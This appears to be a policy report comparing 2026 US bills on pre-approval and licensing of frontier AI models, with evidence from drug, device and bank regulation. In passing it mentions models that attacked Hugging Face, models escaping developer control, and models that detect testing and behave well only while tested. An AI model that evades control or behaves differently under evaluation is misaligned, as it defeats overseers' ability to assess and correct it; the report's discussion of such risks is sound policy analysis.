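Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. The main change is that the new version would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It keeps the IVOs and a government power to block dangerous models but has no binding federal safety standards, which makes it less prescriptive than the proposed MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act.

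The revision would avoid a gap in protection, because California could keep enforcing SB 53 while Commerce wrote its rules. States could also experiment with tougher requirements, including licences. However, a developer might then have to satisfy the federal government and several states with different rules. The revision also has a political drawback, because Obernolte, who had been the bill's leading Republican, has not formally joined it. The bill will need Republican votes to pass the Senate. Trahan has said the two are still talking.

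### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale used in SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

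*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft combines a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual figure, with a revenue test of $500 million. It would therefore cover smaller models than the FRONTIER Act, but fewer small companies. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, estimates that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would meet the criteria in the policy framework behind the draft.

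Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. As under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. But Commerce could not issue an order itself. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, who could halt the model for 45 days. Other federal agencies could not stop a model on their own authority.

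Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licensing standards, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That seems likely, because developers would choose among evaluators who had certified themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that sold easy audits would at least risk losing its licence.

Other critics focused on the court. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it does not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. The draft would also stop state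 legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thought it would probably make models harder to block than they are now.

Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, objected that the draft was too rigid. It would override the main state laws but not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law to strengthen the rules. Hashim did find some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

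Anthropic replied that the draft represented proposals it had advocated publicly since June. That is only partly convincing. Khan describes the June framework as a testing system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which government could block or reverse deployments that failed, whereas the draft requires proving an imminent catastrophe to a judge, which is a much higher bar. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough". The company would revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

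There is a reasonable case for involving a judge early, because officials explained so little when they restricted Anthropic's models in June. But the draft protects developers by leaving the model in use while the government argues its case. The FRONTIER Act would stop the model first and allow an appeal later, which is safer when a few days' delay could lead to deaths. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting an emergency order take effect immediately and requiring a judge to review it within a week.

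### Mandatory testing without a veto

OpenAI proposed a different compromise in June 2026. Its blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan annotated, would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the results.

Suppose Alder submits its model and the deadline passes. As under S. 2938, Alder could release the model even if the tests had shown it to be dangerous. If CAISI was short of staff and had completed only half its tests, Alder could release the model without knowing whether it was dangerous. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release.

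The deadline clearly helps new companies because, unlike the delays in EPA's chemical reviews, a slow evaluation would not keep anyone out of the market. The public would instead bear the risk of the delay.

OpenAI's proposal would put pressure on developers in other ways, through yearly outside audits, a link between safety requirements and government purchasing, and liability for severe harms with no blanket exemption. A developer that released a model after a bad evaluation might find it hard to convince a court that it had been careful. But Khan notes that the proposal states liability only as a general principle and never defines "severe risk", a term several of its provisions depend on. It would also override state laws before anyone has agreed on how to measure some of the dangers it covers, such as loss of control.

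The blueprint promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups. Khan replies that audits and tests would still act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up enters the frontier tier, and that the burden depends on where the threshold lies and who pays, both of which OpenAI left open. Khan also questions the plan to build a private auditing industry from scratch for roughly five companies, since government assessors might be faster and more independent. They could also test a newcomer that no private auditor wanted as a client, if Congress gave them enough staff.

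## Bills that require permission to train or release

Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may release a model unless someone blocks the release. Three proposals from late 2026 would give the government more control beforehand, and they differ mainly in when a developer would need the government's agreement. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require it just before release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would have the government test a model before the developer's own staff use it. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a permit to work on advanced AI at all.

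Requiring permission earlier covers more dangers. OpenAI had not yet released the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, so a rule about release would have come too late. But earlier review also gives officials less to examine. Before training there is no model to test, so they have to judge a plan, the company's security and a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

| Proposal | Where the gate stands | Who examines the model | Who decides | If the official does nothing |
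|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Release is unlawful |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside the company | The Secretary of Commerce | Release is probably lawful if the model has been through testing and meets the standards |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Before work on advanced AI, and again before deployment | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The head of that department | Work and deployment are unlawful |

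### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 as part of a package of AI safety bills. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, described the bill as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create a "full-on licensing regime" in which every advanced model needs approval before release. This is pre-approval rather than a developer licence, because permission is given for each model.

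Hashim and colleagues also think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is true of the two cases in June, when officials decided who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the bill would still change the law greatly. OpenAI could have refused the request to limit GPT-5.6, whereas under the MONITOR Act a developer that went ahead without approval would be breaking the law even if nobody had asked it to wait.

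Suppose Alder plans to release a model on 1 March, and on 25 February the regulator asks for another round of tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder could release on time unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order. Under the MONITOR Act, it would miss its date even though nobody had found anything wrong. The regulator's deadline and the consequences of missing it would therefore affect Alder about as much as the safety standard. If a missed deadline counted as approval, Alder would be protected from delay, but the regulator would again have only a power to object. A law could instead require written reasons for any extension. Alder would still need approval before release, but an idle or hostile regulator would be easier to challenge.

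The MONITOR Act relies on IVOs to examine models. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, compares such private assessors with government testing. Private firms could keep pace with developers that release models every few months, and might protect decisions from political interference. But they would depend on the developers for their fees, and would find it harder than a government agency to use classified information about, say, foreign cyberattacks. The bill limits the protection from political interference, because a government regulator would still give the final approval.

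A shortage of IVOs would also matter more if approval depended on an IVO's report than it would under the FRONTIER Act. Under that act, a very large developer that could not find an IVO would risk fines but could probably keep releasing models. Under an approval requirement, a developer without an IVO would have no report to submit. Private assessors would then control entry as effectively as the regulator, but would not have to explain to a new company why they turned it away.

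In September, Schiff (2026) praised another kind of monitor in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. The idea was to place "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", and Schiff wanted a law extending it to all of them. The House draft goes further in this direction than Schiff's bill.

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Of the SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. Its details may change, because Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts and congressional committees for comments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026: *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety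 Legislation*).

The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills for these reasons.

Whether this counts as pre-approval depends on what happens after the tests. The Secretary can block a release, which suggests that a developer may release a tested model unless the Secretary objects. But the standards bind the developer, so releasing a model that fails them would be unlawful even if the Secretary didn't object. If that reading is right, official delays would be less of an obstacle than under the MONITOR Act, though delays in testing could still hold up every release.

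Resident evaluators have a precedent in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each may stay at one site so that they do not grow too close to the staff. An evaluator who sits with the engineers sees failed experiments and early warnings that would never appear in a document written for the regulator. The arrangement is easy to organise for five established companies, but harder when a new one qualifies. If a sixth company reaches the threshold in January and the government needs until June to recruit and clear a team, that company loses five months while its rivals already have evaluators on site.

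Testing before internal use might have helped in July, depending on whether a developer's own tests count as use. If they do, evaluators would have to examine a model before the company had finished examining it, and would need somewhere very secure to work. Otherwise, an accident like the one in July could happen again before the model reached the point where testing was required.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the testing bills that also addresses the speed of development. CAISI could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the computing power and other inputs it uses. It could also require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people directing the work. Some researchers fear that this process could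 move too fast for anyone to check.

A speed limit can keep the leading company ahead of its competitors. Suppose that on some agreed scale the leader's models score 100 and Alder's score 25, and that CAISI lets no company more than double its score in a year. After two years at the limit, the leader scores 400 and Alder scores 100, so the leader's score is still four times Alder's. Alder can catch up only if the leader chooses to go more slowly or CAISI sets a looser limit for companies behind the frontier. The looser limit would add little risk, because a company catching up is mostly building things that already exist.

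Developers would face civil penalties for violations and would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. A third party such as Hugging Face might use the liability rule. Jacobs's office promised due process and described the Secretary's emergency authority as targeted at serious and immediate dangers. States could adopt stronger protections, so federal clearance would not necessarily let Alder sell its model nationwide.

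The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, companies might not meet the new standards until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. But officials need the time to write standards and hire evaluators. If the permission requirement took effect before the standards and evaluators were ready, it would block either every company or none.

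### The Ban Superintelligence Act

The most restrictive proposal is H.R. 10538, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on 23 September. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and after that require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced system.

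Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the later stage as a permit system in which laboratories would need the department's permission to work on advanced AI. They would also have to give its secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. These requirements make the bill the closest of the current ones to a developer licence. The worst offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years.

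The secretary alone would decide what counts as "advanced", and could move the threshold as the technology changed. Other bills give officials less discretion. Under S. 2938 a new definition needs a vote of Congress, and under the original FRONTIER Act officials could raise the thresholds but never lower them. Sanders and Casar's approach would let the secretary keep covering developers who learn to build dangerous models with less compute. But a small company could be exempt when it raised money from investors and covered a year later, with a criminal penalty for misjudging whether the rules applied to it.

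*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than the word suggests. It includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition does not specify which humans a system must match or how broad the range must be. If the comparison is with an average adult on office work and school exams, the best models of 2026 arguably qualify already, and the bill would ban products that hundreds of millions of people use. The bill may not cover any existing model if the comparison is with the best specialists in every field. Courts would have to choose between these readings in cases where a defendant faced prison.

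The pause could help or hurt newcomers, depending on where the secretary set the threshold. If it were set at the frontier, only the leaders would have to stop, and companies behind them could use the time to catch up. If it were lower, nobody could train a competitor to the models already on sale, and the leaders would keep their customers until the department was ready. That might take a while, because there are few existing AI agencies for the department to absorb. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after its founding law, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies.

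Several current employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself. They argue that no permit standard would be good enough for a system that could escape human control, so the law should prohibit such a system. Anyone who accepts that premise will see the delays and lost competition as minor drawbacks, but a skeptic may object that the bill gives one official control over a whole industry to prevent something that may never happen.

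The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won a majority in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban on the first day of the new Congress. Wilkins leaves open whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill. All three proposals would have to be reintroduced in January, when pending bills lapse, and would need President Trump's signature. He has resisted calls for more oversight.

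### Access 45 days before release

Another Senate bill would require developers to provide access to a model 45 days before its release. To launch on 1 March, Alder would have to provide access by 15 January. It could then release the model after the wait without anyone's approval. The usefulness of the wait depends on whether other laws let an official act if an evaluator finds something alarming. The main advantage for a new company is that it knows from the start when the wait will end.

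Supporters tried to pass the bill quickly in September, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the attempt. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. One senator's objection is enough to defeat such an attempt, so the episode is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

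Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by government and mandatory independent evaluations before deployment (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition also opposed giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The MONITOR and SAFE bills meet most of these requests.

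A court could also require a single company to meet a condition before building new models. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If the state won, OpenAI would have to meet a requirement that its competitors did not face.

### The safety case for pre-approval

One argument for making developers wait for permission is that some harms can't be undone, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights. A company can switch off a closed model, but by then a user may already have gotten the design for a pathogen from it.

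Developers also bear only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose Alder is worth $5 billion and expects to earn $2 billion from a new model, which would bring its customers another $3 billion in benefits. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the total benefit, so the public would be better off if Alder did not release the model. But Alder cannot lose more than the $5 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. A rational company would release the model even under a strict liability law. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and the usual remedy is a rule that applies before any harm occurs. Compulsory insurance can partly serve the same purpose, though no insurer could pay $10 trillion either.

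The third argument for pre-approval is that it gives developers a strong reason to test their models, because they cannot release an untested one. Under a halt power, the official must show that a model is dangerous, and has little evidence if the developer has not looked for dangers. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation partly by the regulator's power to require a minimum of experiments and base its permission on the results. Sexton notes that the FRONTIER Act has a related gap, since it never requires anyone to judge, before a model reaches the public, whether the government should block it.

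Sexton argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology in this way. Cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the safety regulator acts afterwards, through recalls. Medicines and reactors do need permission, and their risks are more like the worst AI risks because a mistake can injure many people before anyone notices.

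Sexton's proposal is milder than some of the memo's language. Sexton wants mandatory reviews of both capabilities and safeguards, decisions that expire and can be reversed, early access for defenders of critical infrastructure, and rules light enough not to deter competitors. Sexton denies that the aim is to give the government a standing veto, arguing that the administration already has one in practice. But a model that failed the review could not be released, which is a veto in the ordinary sense. It would differ from the current arrangement in having published criteria and in who makes the decision.

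A rough calculation shows what the case depends on. Suppose 1 in 100 new frontier models would cause $200 billion of harm if released. A review delays every model by two months, which costs the public $500 million in lost use. It also wrongly rejects 10% of safe models, at a cost of $2 billion each before the developer can put things right. If the review catches a share *d* of the dangerous models, its average net benefit per model, in billions of dollars, is

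0.01 × *d* × 200 − 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.1 × 2 = 2*d* − 0.7.

In an example with invented figures, pre-approval gains about $0.9 billion per model if tests catch 80% of dangerous models, breaks even if they catch about 35%, and loses $0.3 billion if they catch 20%. People who disagree about pre-approval mostly disagree about two of these figures. If the worst case is a $2 trillion pandemic, pre-approval is worth its cost even if it catches only one dangerous model in 28. If officials can usually contain the harm after release and keep it to $20 billion, pre-approval costs more than it saves even with perfect tests, and a power to halt models is the better choice.

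The calculation leaves out the danger that weak tests will make people less careful. Customers may take more risks with a model the government has approved, and its developer may stop looking for problems once the model passes. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe "is an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants oversight to continue after release.

### Whether officials could run the tests

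Guha and colleagues raised the main practical objection to licensing in 2024. They argued that regulators lacked both the accepted tests needed to decide on a license and enough expertise to interpret them.

Carpenter and Ezell take approval regulation seriously, but they also found that it suits AI poorly in several ways. Users and other companies can change a model after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools, whereas a medicine is a fixed substance at a stated dose. Researchers can use medical trials to estimate how often known side effects occur, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. A medicine mostly harms the patient who takes it, while an AI system may harm people who have never used it. Several firms may also share responsibility for the final AI product. Carpenter and Ezell concluded that lighter forms of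 regulation could help governments learn enough to overcome some of these problems.

*Certified Safe* (2024), by Cole Salvador, answers part of the objection by proposing a system that covers only the largest AI projects. They would need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment, followed by monitoring. Such a narrow system needs fewer experts, but they still need the same tests. The paper lists reliable experiments and the choice of a pass mark among the main difficulties.

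By late 2026 officials had shown they could answer some narrow questions quickly. CAISI evaluators compared Anthropic's old and new safeguards within the 18 days the export controls lasted, and government staff studied GPT-5.6 for about a month before its planned launch. These tests had clear goals, such as finding out whether a known technique still got past a safeguard.

Other dangers are much harder to measure. Khan writes that there are still no agreed metrics for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Khan expects the necessary methods and assessors to take several years to develop. This is a problem for the SAFE AI Act, because CAISI would have to measure the growth of capabilities before it could limit it. Limits on computing power would be easier to check, but they would miss progress from better algorithms. Models can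 sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during the test would pass.

CAISI also has a budget of only $15 million a year, according to Sexton, who considers it too small for systematic testing. It would pay for 50 specialists at $300,000 each and leave nothing for computers. Sexton wants at least $100 million, a figure that the conservative America First Policy Institute and an early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill also proposed. Even that is small compared with the $1 billion that a company would have to spend on AI over three years to count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Congress could raise CAISI's budget without passing any of these bills, and doing so would suggest that it is serious about them.

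Guha and colleagues' objection is therefore still strong against a general requirement that a model be "safe", but weaker against a pre-approval rule that covers a few measurable dangers, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. Even then, someone must set the threshold for approval. Every other model Anthropic tried could also produce the code that led to the order against Fable 5, which suggests judging a new model by how much it adds to what people can already get. That standard would help newcomers, since a model that merely caught up with the leaders would add little. But each small addition could pass while the total danger kept growing. An absolute limit would avoid this, but it would have to apply to models already on sale. Otherwise, an established company could keep selling an ability that a new company was forbidden to match.

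### The constitutional question

Any requirement to get a permit before publishing information raises a free speech problem under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from speaking until an official agrees. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling sets no precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may have more room to regulate what code does.

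Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, since nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. Selling access to a closed model looks more like an ordinary commercial service. A developer might reply that the model's answers are speech, which no Supreme Court decision has settled. The government's best defence would be that it is regulating dangerous abilities, as it does with medicines, and not the content of a model's answers. That defence would be much weaker if the approval system also judged political bias or misinformation.

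If a court did treat release as speech, the approval procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go promptly to court and prove that the film was unprotected. A regulator that could block a model by not replying would fail that test. The burden of proof is harder to reconcile with pre-approval, which requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough. A fixed deadline and fast review by a judge would meet the first two requirements, and they are also the protections that a new company with one product and a few months of cash would need most.

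## What licensing did to entry in medicines, medical devices and banking

American frontier AI developers have never worked under a permanent approval law, so most of the evidence on how such a law would affect new companies comes from other industries. Makers of medicines and high-risk medical devices need permission for each product, and a bank needs a charter before it can open. Economists have tried to measure how many products or firms these requirements kept out and, for medicines, how the public benefited.

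### Medicines after 1962

Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse a new drug, and could do so only if the manufacturer had not shown that it was safe. That year, Congress removed the deadline, required proof that each drug worked, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people. A company that heard nothing from the regulator now had to keep waiting, as chemical companies would half a century later. Public pressure for the law came from thalidomide, which had caused birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old rules.

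In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the average number of new chemical entities fell from 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug made from a single compound that nobody has sold before.

The law may not explain all of that fall, because introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. Peltzman therefore estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, based on the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. His model, fitted to data from 1948 to 1962, accounted for almost all of the earlier fall. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced. The United States also fell behind Britain, with 1.13 times as many new drugs in 1960–61 but only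 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Peltzman also estimated that the law had doubled the cost of developing each new drug and delayed the return on that investment by at least two years.

Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were all useless. To find out whether they were, Peltzman looked at how demand for new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them. Doctors misled by advertising would have prescribed a new drug heavily at first and then less often. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had an average market share of 8.3% after one year and the same share after four, and their prices fell only slightly relative to those of older drugs. Peltzman concluded that buyers had wasted about $0.4 million in the first year on drugs that disappointed them. The drugs introduced in a typical year before the law were worth about $43 million more to buyers that year than they cost. For each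 year's missing drugs, the benefits lost over their lifetimes exceeded the waste avoided by $330 million to $400 million. Peltzman compared this net loss to a tax of 5–10% on all prescriptions.

The study soon met with criticism. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal, and a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive described the policy community's reception of such research as "exceedingly chilly". The estimate leaves out safety, so it does not offset the 5–10% tax with the benefit of avoiding another thalidomide. Continued prescriptions are also a weak test of whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway and their doctors may credit the drug. The forecast relies on only 15 years of data, so what looks like an effect of the law could be due to some other change in the industry.

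Peltzman's own figures also contain some evidence that approval screened out bad drugs. On a deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20%) were ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 (about 10%) from 1964–70. Peltzman thought the difference too uncertain to rely on, and calculated that waste had fallen only in proportion to the total benefit from new drugs. On that view, an arbitrary limit on the number of new drugs would have worked about as well as the FDA's judgement.

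Approval can also help companies by making customers more willing to buy. Peltzman acknowledged that if doctors distrusted manufacturers' claims, independent certification might increase demand by more than it increased costs. A private certifier would struggle to provide this service because doctors could use its findings without paying, and would doubt its independence if manufacturers paid. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied whether drug approval suits AI, has also argued that approval can enlarge a market by giving buyers confidence. That confidence should help new companies most, since customers already know the established ones.

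Peltzman found that initial demand for new drugs did not rise after 1962, when US law began requiring proof that they worked. But the FDA had been checking drugs for safety since 1938, so this only tests whether adding proof that a drug worked gave buyers more confidence. Approval might increase confidence more in a market that has no approval system, such as frontier AI.

### Why an honest regulator may still favour established firms

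Peltzman counted products, but a large company can lose several products and still survive. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, cites evidence that the 1962 law reduced innovation more among small drug companies than among large ones. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Carpenter showed that large firms could have an advantage even without influence over the regulator, although many economists would suspect regulatory capture.

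In Carpenter's model, the regulator wants to protect its reputation for safety and cannot easily take back an approval. During a review, it observes the harm that a drug causes in trials:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, and σz(t) is random variation. The regulator estimates μ from the results and approves the drug once the estimate is low enough that more data isn't worth waiting for. Waiting is most valuable when the regulator is very uncertain.

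An established firm has an advantage because the regulator has already seen its other products. Suppose the regulator's uncertainty about a new drug, measured as a variance, is 1 for a familiar firm and 4 for a newcomer. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the familiar firm starts at 1 and the newcomer at 1/4. If each month of testing adds 1/12, the newcomer needs nine months of tests to reach its rival's starting point. Familiarity can even help a firm with a below-average safety record, because the regulator has less to learn about it. A long review also costs a large company a smaller share of its assets, while a delay to a single product may cripple a start-up.

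Carpenter's model also predicts "early entrant protection", meaning that the first products for a disease get faster approval than later ones. Patients who have no treatment press the regulator to approve one. Once they have a drug, they push less hard for the next, even if it is better. Large companies benefit more often because they can often afford to enter a market sooner, but a start-up that is first to treat a disease would have the same advantage.

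Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues (2010) tested this prediction in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, using 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. The later a drug entered its market, the longer the review took. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order added 3.6 months to the expected approval time. The pattern depended heavily on the disease's characteristics but not on the firm, which suggests pressure from patients rather than regulatory capture. The pattern also seemed stronger after the 1962 law.

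Approval of the second drug for a disease took only about a week longer than approval of the first. The sample excludes drugs that the FDA never approved, so it cannot show whether late entrants were more likely to fail or give up.

If Carpenter is right, faster approvals for large firms do not prove that those firms have captured the regulator, and preventing capture would not be enough to make licensing fair to newcomers. The conflict-of-interest rules in the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework could keep officials honest, but those officials would still know OpenAI better than a company applying for the first time.

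### Medical devices

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of its kind spent 34% longer in the approval process than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. An earlier version of the study, in Stern's doctoral dissertation (2014), *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, covered 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants, for which companies applied between 1977 and 2007. Stern compared the first device in each FDA product category with the first rival whose maker applied after the FDA had approved that device.

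The difference probably arises because the FDA has a standard way to test medicines, usually with three phases of clinical trials. Devices vary far more, so the first applicant may have to find out by trial and error what evidence the agency wants. Stern cites Acorn Cardiovascular, which thought its heart device was close to approval in 2002. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

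The delay seemed to depend on whether the FDA had published its criteria. New technology did not explain it, since some devices that used technology the agency already understood still took longer when they fell into a new administrative category. For nine kinds of device, approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA issued formal guidance, though some of that drop might have happened anyway as officials gained experience. The FDA did not issue guidance for drug-coated stents until 2008, six years after the first application, and by then it had already approved four of them.

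Stern estimated that the extra wait added more than 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market, which averaged about $94 million. In return, the pioneer had an average of 3.8 years before the FDA approved a competitor. A government could compensate pioneers further by extending their legal protection from rivals. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a November 2026 review of European device rules, describes a model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development effort for the European market by about 13%. But customers would then wait longer for competition.

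Small companies were less likely to be first with a new kind of device. Among makers of heart and circulatory devices, Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reported that private companies with revenue below $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of truly new ones. The approval process may not be the only cause, since inventing a new kind of device is expensive even without regulation.

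*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) provides better evidence of causation by comparing types of device that the FDA deregulated with types that it did not. Deregulation increased the quantity and quality of new technologies, particularly among small and inexperienced firms. This suggests that approval costs had been holding some of these firms back.

### New banks

A bank charter is closer to a developer licence than to pre-approval. Founders need a federal or state charter, and deposit insurance if they want to accept insured deposits. The application fees are small compared with the capital they must raise. *Where Are All the New Banks* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) reports that the median state charged $3,000 to file an application but required $1.5 million in initial capital. New York State said a successful bank in New York City might need more than $30 million.

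From 1976 to 2009, founders opened an average of more than 130 new banks a year. From 2010 to 2015, they opened four in total. Regulators had tightened many rules after the financial crisis, and critics blamed those rules for the drop in new banks. But interest rates had also fallen almost to zero, and the weak economy had reduced demand for loans.

Adams and Gramlich tried to separate these causes with a model of whether a new bank opened in each American county in each year. The model included interest rates, local income, population, borrowers' credit records and variables for different periods of regulation. They used it to estimate that at least 75% of the decline would have occurred without the new rules. They said the damage from regulation was harder to measure because the rules changed at the same time as the economy, so the rest of the decline is not an estimate of that damage.

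Some simpler evidence supported their conclusion. New banks have no older loans that still earn higher rates, so low interest rates hurt them more than established banks. Existing banks had also greatly reduced their expansion into new areas, and rules that applied only to new banks could not explain that. In 2009, for example, the federal deposit insurer began requiring new banks to follow their approved business plans for seven years instead of three. That might discourage founders, but it would not stop an established bank from opening a branch in another town.

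Few new banks opened even after the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate above 5% in 2023, which suggests that low rates had not been the main problem. In *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) found that founders opened fewer than seven banks a year on average from 2010 to 2024. They concluded that technology was the main cause of the shortage, because online banking lets large banks serve distant customers cheaply and spread the cost of software across many accounts. They also found that heavier regulation and higher initial capital discouraged new banks. They measured regulation mainly by the length of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, which covers the whole economy and is only a rough guide to the burden on banks.

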